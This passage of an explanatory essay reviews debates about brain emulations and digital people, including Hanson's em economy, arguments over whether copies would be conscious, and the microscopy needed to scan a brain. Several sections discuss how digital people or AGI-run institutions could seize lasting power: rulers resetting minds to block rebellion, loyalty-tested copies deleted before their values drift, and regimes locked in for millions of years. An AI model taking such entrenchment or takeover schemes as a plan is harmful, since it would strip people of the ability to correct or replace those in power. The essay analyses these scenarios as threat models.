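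Biological humans would lose their jobs and live on their investments. If the economy doubled every month, their savings might too, provided they kept them. Caplan doubts they would keep them, because ems would live through millennia in a single calendar year. He calculates that even a 0.5% chance that any given generation of ems seizes human property adds up to about a 40% chance per year. Hanson replies that he offered only "a reasonable hope", and that he can say little about what happens after the em era, which he expects to last a year or two.

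### Could an economy double every month?

Hanson uses an economic doubling time of one month throughout the book, within a range of one week to one month. He supports this with evidence from manufacturing and from past growth. Machine shops today take one to three months to make machines equal in quantity and value to their own, and a 3D printer that can print half its own parts in three days might reproduce itself in one to five weeks. Foragers' economies doubled about every 250,000 years, farmers' every 1,000 and industrial ones every 15, so each era grew 67 to 250 times faster than the last. A similar jump would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

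The historical argument is weak because it extrapolates from only two jumps. Hanson's 2001 paper cited his projection, based on an earlier version of the argument, that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. He said the date was very uncertain, but it has passed without any such change.

Caplan calls monthly doubling of the economy the "single craziest claim" in Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on the blog Bet On It, he objects that a printer copying itself on a bench doesn't have to wait for planning permission, ore or a suitable site, as a growing economy does. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson responds in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the same reasoning would have ruled out farming and industry. Obstacles delayed those eras, he argues, but people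 eventually overcame them, and a city or nation that cleared the way for ems might soon dominate the world. Caplan replies on Bet On It that faster change runs into more obstacles, and sooner. He considers odds of one in a million generous for monthly doubling, even if ems exist.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* provides newer and better evidence, using US government data on what 398 industries buy from one another and how much equipment each needs. It estimates how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if machines did all the work and technology otherwise did not change. With allowances for robots, computing, poorer ores, cleaner energy and construction delays, output doubles in about 1.2 years if factories run around the clock with normal downtime. The doubling time is about 2.2 years when people consume part of the output instead of reinvesting it.

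That is more than ten times faster than the world economy grows now, but more than ten times slower than Hanson's estimate. The calculation assumes the economy has already shifted heavily into construction, metals and machinery, which is expected to take several years, and it leaves out zoning restrictions. It also assumes AI that needs little hardware, with one server replacing over a hundred workers. Emulated people might need far more hardware each, which would lengthen the doubling time and make chip factories a more serious constraint. Some commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion* already suspected that chips would be the bottleneck.

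The monthly doubling time Hanson describes could still arrive later, through better technology. Forethought estimates that if robots improve as fast as the economy as a whole has, their growth rate will double after every three doublings in their number. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the robot population would be doubling about every three weeks after five and a half years. There would then be some 4,000 times as many robots, and limits on land, energy or political tolerance could well have slowed growth before that point.

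Caplan's position depends on how well an economy can work around shortages. Hanson's equation lets more of one input make up for less of another, which is why keeping 5% of the economy for humans lengthens the doubling time only from 18 to 27 months. But extra steel can't replace a building permit, and if even one such essential input grows slowly, it limits growth in the whole economy. Still, ems would fail to double the growth rate only if obstacles of that kind persisted in every country, even though the first government to remove them could gain enormously. A doubling time of a year or two has much better support than either a doubling time of a month or the near-normal growth Caplan predicts.

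### Would the copies still behave like people?

Much of *The Age of Em* relies on the analogy that ems, being copies of humans, will do what humans usually do in a given situation. Caplan thinks Hanson's own account of selection undermines this. An employer who could choose a few hundred workers out of billions might pick the most docile workaholics on Earth, and we would learn little about them by studying ordinary people.

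He goes further in a post on Econlib (2016), arguing that ems would start out as slaves because most humans, and so most legal systems, wouldn't regard them as human. In his view, masters have a selfish reason to treat workers well only because they can't tell how much a worker is capable of. If they set the quota too high, they punish valuable people for failing at the impossible. With ems, a master could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieved, and demand the same from all the other copies.

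Hanson points out that wages near subsistence would make owning a worker little more profitable than hiring one. He also thinks fear works for routine physical labour but does little for work that needs initiative, and that torturing today's few hundred most productive people would not get more work out of them. Caplan's counterexample is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists worked in fear of execution and quickly built a bomb. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so unless someone was prepared to kill people for their scans, the first ems would be volunteers who expected decent treatment.

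That protects the first ems better than it protects their millionth copies, whose originals may have misjudged what they were agreeing to. The dispute hardly affects the growth forecast, because an enslaved em and an em on subsistence wages both cost about as much as the hardware they run on, and the economy could expand at a similar pace with either. It does affect how the ems' lives would go and how much of the book's social detail is worth believing.

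Alexander worries about the tweaks. An employer could give an em the equivalent of a stimulant with no body to damage, and restore it from a backup if anything went wrong. Someone else might control the em's sense of reward. Alexander expects such changes to produce workers who think only about the task and are only superficially human. Hanson, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, thinks this underestimates how useful ordinary minds are. He argues that breaks make people more productive, letting their minds wander helps them notice hidden problems, and love and friendship sustain working relationships. He offers Alexander himself, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long essays, as an example of someone an em economy would copy more or less unchanged.

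Hanson's evidence that distraction is useful comes from brains that nobody can edit, so it leaves open whether an engineer could remove the distraction and keep its benefits. A reader commenting on his reply described the incentive to try: if a modified em did the same work on 10% less hardware, its copies could take over a whole industry. If minds stay mostly opaque, as Hanson assumes, ems would remain recognisable for longer. But that assumption becomes less plausible the longer ems exist, because they would make ideal subjects for brain research.

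Alexander also objects to the premise that ems will come before human-level AI. Hanson informally asked AI experts, who told him that their fields had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years, which implies a wait of two to four centuries. Alexander complains that Hanson preferred these conversations to surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, and that he consulted no neuroscientists about his guess that emulation would take a century. AI's progress since 2016 strongly supports Alexander's view.

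Anders Sandberg, in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, quotes Hanson as putting the chance of the book's exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand. Hanson expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of futures that met his main assumptions, and in at least 10% of all futures. When he challenged Caplan to check five random pages, Caplan judged them 80% wrong. Hanson went through Caplan's objections, put the figure at 63%, and attributed half of them to Caplan's picture of ems as literally robot-like.

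Sandberg thinks Hanson's economic argument holds even if his predictions about society are wrong, because any worker that factories can produce, em or AI, turns capital almost directly into labour. Karnofsky similarly found Hanson's book valuable for showing how radical the technology could be, but doesn't expect a real world of digital people to much resemble the one it describes.

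## What would make a world of digital people very good or very bad?

An economy of copied workers could grow at the same pace whether the workers' lives were delightful or miserable. In his essay on digital people for Cold Takes, Karnofsky writes that such a future could be very good or very bad, and that how it begins could irreversibly determine which. His hopes and fears both assume that digital people have experiences. An emulated accountant who touches a virtual stove will cry out and pull her hand away, because her original would, whether or not she feels pain. If she does feel it, a server full of digital people without legal protection could be worse than any prison in history.

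### Karnofsky's two arguments for consciousness

Karnofsky relies most on a thought experiment in which electronic devices replace his neurons one at a time and his behaviour never changes. The philosopher David Chalmers developed this argument in the 1990s and called it "fading qualia". Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the painfulness of a burn. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) names gradual replacement and scanning as two ways people might eventually become non-biological.

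In *Digital people*, an essay replying to Karnofsky, Robert Long explains the reasoning. Suppose that the fully electronic Karnofsky has no experiences. His experience must then have ended during the replacement, suddenly or gradually, without his noticing. Halfway through, he might burn his hand, feel only a trace of pain and sincerely describe it as agony. We have no reason to think that behaviour can be so completely disconnected from experience, so the supposition is probably false.

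The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), repeats the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on the brain's material, replacing that material with silicon would affect experience. Seth adds that people's experience can change without their noticing, as psychologists have found in studies of "change blindness". Bradford Saad, who co-wrote the 2025 survey of experts on digital minds, answers both points in *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*. He replies that people in those studies typically miss changes they weren't attending to, whereas Karnofsky could attend closely to his burnt hand. He also points out that Chalmers supports the claim that the material is irrelevant by describing a case in which the opposite view has a consequence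 most people find hard to believe. Block has told Saad that he has changed his mind about whether the argument begs the question.

The consequence is only strange, though, and someone with other reasons to think the material matters could accept it. Chalmers was also arguing only that two systems with the same functional organisation (the same pattern of causes and effects among their parts) have the same experiences. As Saad points out, that leaves open which materials could have the organisation of a brain.

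In his second argument, in the *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky imagines a conversation with a detailed copy of himself. The copy insists that it is conscious, even after he demonstrates that it is software. It reasons just as he does and has access to all the same facts, so he sees no rational basis for thinking it is mistaken. He believes that consciousness, whatever else it may be, is what causes people to say they are conscious, and that what the brain is made of plays no part in this.

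If the copy believes it is conscious without having any experience, the original would have believed the same about himself whether or not he was conscious. A critic could cite the original's experience as evidence that the copy might lack, but that experience would have made no difference to his belief. The argument challenges anyone who trusts their own report of consciousness and dismisses the copy's. It doesn't support a chatbot's claim to be conscious, because the chatbot learned those words from human writing and may produce them in a completely different way.

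### Could silicon do what a neuron does?

The replacement argument depends on a device that does everything a neuron does, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks that replacing a brain with such devices is a fantasy. Long quotes him as saying that the argument dates from a time when people saw neurons as switches. But neurons also take part in the diffusion of small molecules, react to blood flow and change as genes inside them become more or less active. Silicon parts would do these things differently or not at all, so a person's behaviour would change more as more neurons were replaced. The replacement would therefore never produce the absurd case of a person whose consciousness has half faded but who behaves perfectly normally.

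Seth cites the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that a silicon substitute for a neuron would have to detect nitric oxide at an unmanageable number of places, because neurons use it as a signal and it passes freely through cell membranes. He also cites Chintaluri and Vogels, who found in 2023 that some spikes protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals. An engineer who reproduced a neuron's signals without its chemistry would leave out the reason for some of those signals.

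Godfrey-Smith allows that non-biological materials might support a mind if they did everything living tissue does, so he isn't claiming that living tissue has a special essence. But he thinks the usual candidates wouldn't do all of those things.

This objection is weaker against uploads than against brains with silicon implants. A simulation can include the molecules, the blood flow and the genes, and Godfrey-Smith accepts that someone might model those activities in a system built from scratch. Long cites Bostrom's limiting case, in which a computer tracks every elementary particle in the brain using quantum mechanics and nobody needs to know any biology. Bostrom calls that unrealistic, but a modeller could work at any coarser level that still gave the right behaviour. Simulating the extra detail takes more computing power. It also means Karnofsky can't use his first argument, because it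 is hard to describe a series of small steps from a living brain to such a program. Long therefore relies on the second argument, which he thinks succeeds.

### Does a conscious being have to be alive?

Seth would not be convinced that even a perfect simulation was conscious. He defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. A chess program plays a version of chess because playing chess is a matter of what a system does, but a simulated storm makes nothing wet, and Seth thinks consciousness could be more like rain. Someone might object that the storm would feel wet to a simulated person standing in it. Seth replies that this assumes computation is enough for experience. He is right, but the comparison with rain can't show that computation isn't enough, either.

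Seth's positive case starts with the fact that living cells constantly rebuild their own material and maintain their own boundaries, while computers don't. He connects this to consciousness through predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by guessing the causes of its sensory signals and correcting its errors. Some of those guesses are about the state of the body and help keep it alive. He traces the same drive to stay alive down to single cells, and concludes that nobody can cleanly separate the mind's program from the living matter that runs it.

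To establish biological naturalism, Seth needs a feature that consciousness requires and that only living things can have. Saad finds no such feature in the article, and he quotes other commentators who agree. Matthias Michel observes that sponges, bacteria and yeast regulate themselves in the way Seth describes, and that people digest food and fight infections without being aware of it. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of Seth's candidate properties might not be unique to living systems. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's general view but thinks prediction is the wrong foundation. He points out that a male funnel-web spider could avoid surprises for decades by staying in his den but has to leave it to mate, and that a coral that releases its eggs and sperm at the right moment gets no feedback that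 it succeeded.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* distinguishes two versions of biological naturalism. In the first, ordinary computers can never match some broad ability that consciousness requires. An emulated accountant would then fall short of her original in some visible way, and the economic forecasts about digital people may fail along with the moral worry about them. In the second version, computers could match every such ability and still feel nothing, so the emulated accountant would do her job perfectly without experiencing anything.

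Schwitzgebel can't rule out either version, but he finds neither compelling. Most of the leading scientific candidates for what consciousness requires, such as monitoring one's own mental states, seem to be things a computer could do. Against the second version, intelligent aliens have plausibly evolved from many kinds of material, and it would be odd if only the ones built like us had experiences. The second version would also leave consciousness with no important psychological role. That is especially hard to accept for an emulated human, who would describe her pain in detail for reasons that had nothing to do with pain.

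Seth and Saad agree that nobody yet knows whether AI can be conscious, and that creating conscious AI would risk an ethical catastrophe. Still, an accurate emulation is more likely to be conscious than most software, because it reproduces whatever in the brain causes people to report their experiences.

### If digital people felt nothing

Even if digital people were not conscious, Karnofsky expects that they would spread through space and try to preserve the values they believe they hold. Their numbers and speed would make them the main political and military power, so they would probably decide how biological humans lived. Humans could expect a cure for ageing if the two groups were on good terms, but could do little to defend themselves if relations were bad. Karnofsky thinks the stakes would be lower than if digital people were conscious, but still high.

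Uploading would also carry a danger that no one could detect. In Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, a friend called Alice goes digital at a clinic, which anaesthetises her, removes her brain and slices it up for scanning. She remembers falling asleep and then waking without her chronic back pain. When someone asks whether she still has experiences, she says she seems to be the same as before. An Alice with no experiences would give the same answer. In the story, the first customers are adventurous or terminally ill. Later, companies make job offers conditional on going digital, so that new staff can work at their colleagues' speed, and parents follow their grown children. If Seth is right, a whole society could die out this way while everyone in it reported being well.

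### Power over the server

Programmers would create a digital person's surroundings by supplying the signals that her eyes, ears and skin would have sent, and they could leave out whatever nobody wanted. A digital person need not feel ill or hungry, whereas someone with cancer today suffers even if everyone would prefer that they didn't. Software could block the signals of a punch or a gunshot, which would make assault impossible inside the virtual environment. Digital people could also eat whatever they liked and try out other bodies, such as a basketball player's. The only material thing they would need is computing time.

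Digital people would depend on whoever ran their server. Karnofsky considers what might happen if server owners could run anything they liked, including copies of other people. They could experiment on the copies, force them to work, or publish them so that anyone with a server could make and abuse more. Robin Hanson, in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, expects that anyone with direct access to the computers could read the surface of an emulated mind and end any copy stored there. Such crimes could also be hard to discover. If someone stole a copy of an accountant's file, she would still be at her desk, and nobody would report her missing.

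The *Digital People FAQ* includes a deliberately optimistic story in which lawmakers anticipate all this and give digital people full legal rights from the start. Its rules include the following:

- Each new digital person has a prepaid contract with a server company, long enough to last until at least 100 years after the original's birth.
- At first, only adults may have themselves copied, and every copy learns what it is and how to contact key people.
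- The starting environment contains no violence or inflicted suffering, and everyone has ample virtual food and water and some money in the bank.
- The owner can't make significant changes to the environment without the consent of everyone affected.
- The owner must stop running anyone who asks to stop existing.

Copies have their own rights and owe their creators nothing. Anyone who wants to create another copy or a digital child must first buy a long contract for it.

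Some of these rules would need more detail. A copy of a 40-year-old would be guaranteed 60 years, but if the company ran her at a thousandth of human speed, those years would feel like about three weeks. The contract would therefore have to guarantee a speed as well as a date. Once it expired, the owner could switch her off, so she would need savings to pay for more time. The right to stop existing protects against endless torture, since a captive on a server might otherwise never die. But it would also give an owner who wanted the hardware back a reason to make her miserable enough to ask to die.

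Consent is harder still for temporary copies. In Karnofsky's second sketch, someone arranges for a copy to help with a deadline, only half listens to the company's explanation, goes to bed and wakes up in a hotel room as the copy. The copy protests that it wanted to make a copy, not to be one. It remembers agreeing, but it had expected to be the person who carried on. The company lets it finish the work and stop existing, finish the work and retire to a slower life, or stay at normal speed as a kind of identical twin, in which case neither of them may ever make a temporary copy again. The copy's consent is meaningful because it can refuse after learning that it is the copy.

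Every protection of this kind makes copies more expensive or less convenient for employers. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects international competition to put countries that regulate at a disadvantage. If an economy of emulations could double in weeks, a country without such rules might soon be able to overrun its more careful neighbours, and those neighbours might drop their own rules to prevent this.

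### How a society could become permanent

A government could also repeal the protections and permanently prevent anyone from restoring them. Karnofsky argues that such lock-in is possible partly because digital people need not age or die, so a ruler would never have to hand over power and no new generation would grow up with different ideas. Their virtual surroundings need not wear out either, as long as the server kept running.

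Next, the ruler changes the virtual environment's code, either by gaining access to it or by sending robots to alter the server. The new code keeps certain facts fixed, such as who is in power or which religion is dominant. If one of them is about to change, the software blocks the change or returns the whole community, including everyone's mind, to an earlier state. After such a reset, a citizen who had spent months planning a rebellion would not remember planning or wanting one.

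People outside could still hack or destroy the server, but space settlement could put it almost beyond their reach. A growing digital population might use up the energy and metal available in the solar system and leave to find more, which would be easier because digital people wouldn't need air or crops. If an atrocity took place on a server 1,000 light-years away, news of it would take 1,000 years to reach Earth, and a rescue party would need at least another 1,000 to arrive.

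The same methods could protect a good society. Software could prevent any dictator from taking power, or guarantee basic rights for as long as the servers ran. Karnofsky still finds lock-in scary by default. He worries that people might use it hastily, or spread through the galaxy too quickly, before they were wise enough to know what should last.

### Would competition keep societies changing?

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky calls his original treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and lists the reasons past rulers failed to make their regimes permanent. They died, new generations replaced their supporters, they could monitor only a little of what their subjects did, and droughts and shortages upset their plans. Many modern governments have also wanted improvement more than permanence. Advanced technology could weaken all these sources of change, but it would not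 obviously stop one society from attacking another.

Hanson thinks Karnofsky pictures digital people in a kind of afterlife, cut off from the work that keeps their world running, whereas ems would do nearly all of that work. Resetting them to an earlier generation would erase everything they had learned about current equipment and customers. A regime that did this, or spent heavily on spies, would lose to rivals that didn't. A commenter on Hanson's post suggests resetting the minds but keeping the results of their research. Less knowledge would be lost, but the workers would have to relearn their own discoveries after every reset.

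Hanson worries about a world government with no outside rivals, which he thinks is more likely if most ems live in a few big cities. He also worries about a settlement that is much easier to defend than to attack. Karnofsky considers both situations quite possible. A country that developed PASTA a few months before anyone else might gain the equivalent of a several-century lead in technology and take control of everything. Alternatively, the major powers might divide up the galaxy and agree to leave one another alone.

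If competition continued, the result might still be bleak, because the most aggressive and hardest-working beings could fill the galaxy and do little except strive for resources. A third possibility is that the future stays open, perhaps because people deliberately prevented the other two outcomes. Karnofsky argues that if what happens this century determines which outcome we get, this century matters enormously, even if the future stays open.

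He also points out that an open society can become locked in but can't then become open again. Suppose the chance of lock-in is 1% in every century. The probability that a society is still open after n centuries is then 0.99^n, which is 37% after 10,000 years and 0.004% after 100,000. The argument fails if the risk falls towards zero, as it might if a society found a reliable way of preventing lock-in, though a permanent ban on lock-in would itself be a permanent feature of that society.

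### The report on AGI and lock-in

The most detailed analysis is *AGI and Lock-in*, an October 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that Forethought released a year later. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They make no firm claim about whether anyone would build such institutions.

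An institution of this kind would first have to preserve its values exactly. Written laws leave gaps, but a stored mind could give its opinion on situations nobody had foreseen. Computers can protect the file that stores this mind from decay by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each copy of a bit has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong at the next check, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million with three copies, and about once in a hundred million with five.

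Error correction keeps the file intact, but a running mind learns and may change its values as a result. The report's remedy is to start a fresh copy of the original mind whenever a difficult decision arises. The institution could brief many copies differently and let them compare conclusions. A very cautious institution could also ban any line of thought that tended to change minds, even if that ended progress in philosophy. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that frequent resets and some of the tests would raise severe ethical problems if the minds were human.

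Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. It could store copies of everything important across the Earth and later in space, and it could watch every potential rebel. Finnveden and his co-authors are especially confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. They also think it more likely than not that a society could last for trillions of years if it never met aliens.

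The argument that an institution could defeat every rival assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It therefore doesn't refute Hanson, who agrees that lock-in is a real danger once competition has ended. The disagreement is over how likely competition is to end.

The report also weakens the case for linking lock-in to digital people. It predicts that AGI will arrive before emulation and would serve a permanent regime better, because copies of a human could come into conflict, each caring about its own happiness, and human values drift. It is also unclear how much immortality would help rulers stay in power. The report cites an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which estimates that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged. It also cites Bryan Caplan's contrasting view that the deaths of leaders did more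 than anything else to change the ideology of communist Russia and China. Both could be right, since most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging, but those who don't may lead the most stable regimes.

### Copies that act as one organism

In 2010, Shulman suggested how emulated people could give a regime the loyalty it needed. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A government could save one emulation, test it in many staged situations and inspect its software to determine its loyalties. It could then run as many copies as it liked, deleting each after a short period of work, before new experiences could change its values. Billions of copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, with enough left over to assign an officer to every resident.

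Shulman thinks some people would volunteer for this. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Somebody with that view might accept deletion as calmly as Hanson's spurs do. Others might accept it for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Emulations willing to be deleted would be more productive, like the surgeon restarted from a rested copy, so in an unregulated market their copies would soon outnumber everyone else's.

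War would be less frightening to such a group. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its rival in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to the retaliation. Ordinary citizens would face a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism would face a temporary shortage of copies and could make more on the hardware it captured.

Shulman also sees a benefit in letting two countries that distrust each other form joint inspection teams of copies, some loyal to each side. The inspectors could search everywhere for forbidden weapons, because both sides would regularly return them to an earlier saved state, erasing their memory of any other secrets. Agreements of this kind might prevent the ruthless competition that Karnofsky fears, in which emulations would accept any change to their minds that made them more productive. But the agreements might also amount to a world government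 with terrible values.

Hanson doubts that superorganisms would grow very large. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that firms and teams share values much more closely than nations do, because agreement gets harder as groups grow. Copies that do different jobs learn different things and can't easily be merged back into one mind. A single version that did every job would do each one worse than a specialist. Hanson thinks contracts and property rights would secure most of the same benefits more efficiently, since an em could agree to the terms of its life before it was created.

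These are good reasons to doubt that superorganisms would take over the whole economy. They are weaker for armies and police forces, where many people do nearly identical work and a ruler who feared a coup might accept less innovation in exchange for guards who never changed their minds.

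## What would it take to emulate a human brain?

Emulating a human brain would require scanning it to record how one person's neurons are connected. It would also require functionalisation, which means working out the rules by which neurons respond and change, because the map of connections (the connectome) doesn't include them. Nobody has scanned a human brain in enough detail, and nobody would know how to run the result. One scanned brain would be enough to make many copies, such as an army of guards.

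### How much detail is enough?

Both parts get harder as the emulation needs more detail. A model that tracked every atom would leave nothing out, but no foreseeable computer could run it. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a coarser model will do, because of a property called scale separation. In systems with this property, small-scale events affect the larger scale so simply that a modeller can replace them with a summary. For example, an engineer can predict what a program will do from its bits, without following the electric currents in the chip. Turbulent water lacks scale separation, because small eddies change large ones too much for a modeller to leave them out.

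Modellers can ignore detail below some level if the brain is like a computer, but Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain is like turbulence, with even the smallest details affecting the whole. They mention experiments in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed. These results suggest that a model can't safely average over groups of neurons, but they don't show that individual molecules matter.

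John Fiala, a participant in the workshop behind the roadmap, proposed a series of levels, each adding detail to the one before. Sandberg and Bostrom then estimated what a human emulation would require at each level, and the table gives their 2008 figures. FLOPS are arithmetic operations per second, and the last column gives the earliest year in which they expected $1 million to buy enough processing power, if supercomputers kept improving at the same pace.

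| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Processing (FLOPS) | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008 |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons, states of synapses | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a cell | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044 |
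| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10^7 | 10^26 | 2048 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 | 2052 |
| 9 | Positions of those complexes in the cell | 10^9 | 10^30 | 2063 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 |

In an informal poll, most workshop participants favoured levels 4 to 6. Two hoped that a coarser model would be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Even within the majority's range, level 6 takes ten million times as much processing as level 4. The dates also depend heavily on how fast computers are assumed to improve. Sandberg and Bostrom's alternative estimate, based on the slower improvement of ordinary computers, moves the date for level 5 from 2033 to 2068.

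Simulating a body would add little to the processing required. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a full set of muscles would take about 10^14 FLOPS, and a convincing environment for all the senses several times that, which is less than a thousandth of the level 4 figure. It is less clear how closely the simulated body must match the original. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a view that a person's temperament depends on her own hormones, and her motor skills on the exact proportions of her limbs. Opponents point out that people lose limbs and organs without becoming someone else.

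### From a shortage of computers to a shortage of data

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely obstacles were computing power and the money to build large scanning facilities. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues concluded that a lack of data is the more fundamental limit. Models the size of a mammal's brain still strain computer memory and the links between chips, but brain models in general are "severely data-constrained", which faster computers wouldn't fix.

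In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran the largest human-scale simulation, with 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that they had no wiring diagram, so they extrapolated the connections from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number. Better hardware would have made the simulation faster, but it would not have made the wiring more accurate.

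A model needs data because every simulated neuron has adjustable settings, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how quickly the cell recovers after firing. Schons estimates that a fairly simple neuron has 100 to 10,000 of them. The most direct way to find these settings is to record what each neuron does in a living brain, but no one can do this in humans. Surgeons and researchers using a fine electrode probe have recorded up to about 100 human neurons at once. Optical methods in mice can record about a million cells some 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion readings a second, nearly a million times as many. Better cameras alone won't close the gap, because brain tissue scatters light and single cells become invisible below a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres.

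Even a complete recording of a brain's activity might not be enough to determine how to model it. A neuron might stay inactive because its inputs are weak, or because strong excitatory inputs cancel strong inhibitory ones. Models based on these two explanations could match the same recording but behave differently in a new situation. To tell them apart, experimenters have to intervene, for instance by making neurons sensitive to light, switching one on and observing how the others respond. This technique, optogenetics, is routine in laboratory animals but not currently an option for mapping a living human brain.

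Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, all of which survive in dead tissue. Researchers would work out the relationship in small animals, where they can measure both structure and function, and then apply it to larger brains. The Allen Institute also expects that scientists will have to infer the function of some human neurons this way. Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, which is some evidence that the approach can work. But strength is only one of many parameters, and a relationship that holds in a fish might fail in a human. Schons calls the approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored".

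### Two ways to photograph a synapse

The human brain's 86 billion neurons fill about 1.2 litres. The neocortex, its folded outer layer, has an estimated 164 trillion synapses. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, and the gap between the two sides of a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Researchers want voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, between 10 and 20 nanometres wide so that they can follow the fibres and find the synapses. A one-millimetre voxel from an MRI scanner covers the same volume as a quadrillion ten-nanometre voxels.

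Every existing scanning method with the resolution emulation would require destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, remove it from the skull and cut it up. If they discover later that they failed to record an essential protein, they may not be able to measure it then, which is a strong reason to practise on whole animal brains first.

An electron microscope scans stained slices of brain tissue, typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick, with a beam of electrons. It gives very sharp images of the cells' outlines, and almost all existing connectomes come from it. But the images are grey and contain little information about which neurotransmitter a cell releases or which receptors are on the other side of the synapse, so two synapses that look alike in them may work differently.

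Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show finer detail. Such a microscope can't separate objects closer together than about 250 nanometres. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel, similar to the absorbent material in nappies, and add water to make it swell. If the gel swells sixteenfold in every direction, details that were 16 nanometres apart end up about 250 apart, which is far enough for the microscope to separate them. A 2025 method called LICONN achieves roughly this, resolving about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. Technicians can also attach coloured labels to particular proteins, so the same image can show both the wiring and some of the chemistry. The drawback is that sixteenfold expansion multiplies volume by about 4,100, so a whole human brain would swell to about five cubic metres of gel.

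### How many microscopes?

A short calculation gives the size of the job for electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues put the sustained speed of the fastest ones, which scan with 91 beams at once, at 100 to 200 million voxels a second after allowing for downtime. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10^17 voxels at ten nanometres. At the higher speed,

5 × 10^17 voxels ÷ (2 × 10^8 voxels per second) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 80 years

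Scanning a whole mouse brain would take one microscope 80 years, or twenty microscopes four years. This is a projection, since nobody has yet scanned a whole mouse brain in this way. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so scanning it would take one microscope about 190,000 years.

Expansion microscopy looks worse at the speed the LICONN team achieved. They imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, or about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain would take nearly 900,000 microscope-years. They used a standard, relatively cheap microscope that captured about 17 million voxels a second. ExA-SPIM, another instrument for expanded tissue, captures 946 million, about 56 times as many, which would reduce the total to roughly 16,000 microscope-years.

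| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | What the figure relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | Sustained speed of existing machines |
| Expansion microscopy, as demonstrated | 900,000 | One sample of 0.001 cubic millimetres |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 16,000 | A microscope that nobody has built |

The last figure is a target rather than a measurement, since it assumes a microscope with the speed of ExA-SPIM and the resolution of LICONN. ExA-SPIM currently resolves details of about 250 nanometres, which is far too coarse to trace every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues see combining the two as the clear way to scale up, and it appears to be physically possible.

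Much of LICONN's twelvefold advantage over electron microscopy comes from its voxels, which are 2.4 times larger than the ones in the electron-microscope calculation. If 15-nanometre voxels were fine enough, electron microscopy would need only about 56,000 microscope-years. Expansion microscopy would take longer if each piece of tissue had to be imaged several times to show different sets of proteins. Four full passes would raise its total from 16,000 microscope-years to 64,000.

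With either method, many microscopes can work in parallel. Sixteen thousand could finish in a year, and at today's price for an ExA-SPIM system ($175,000 to $250,000) they would cost $3 billion to $4 billion, excluding staff, buildings and chemicals. Finishing in five years with electron microscopes would take about 38,000 machines, each costing between $500,000 and $10 million. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Every figure for a human brain therefore assumes that the process will work as well on a volume more than a million times larger than any tested so far.

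### Turning pictures into a wiring diagram

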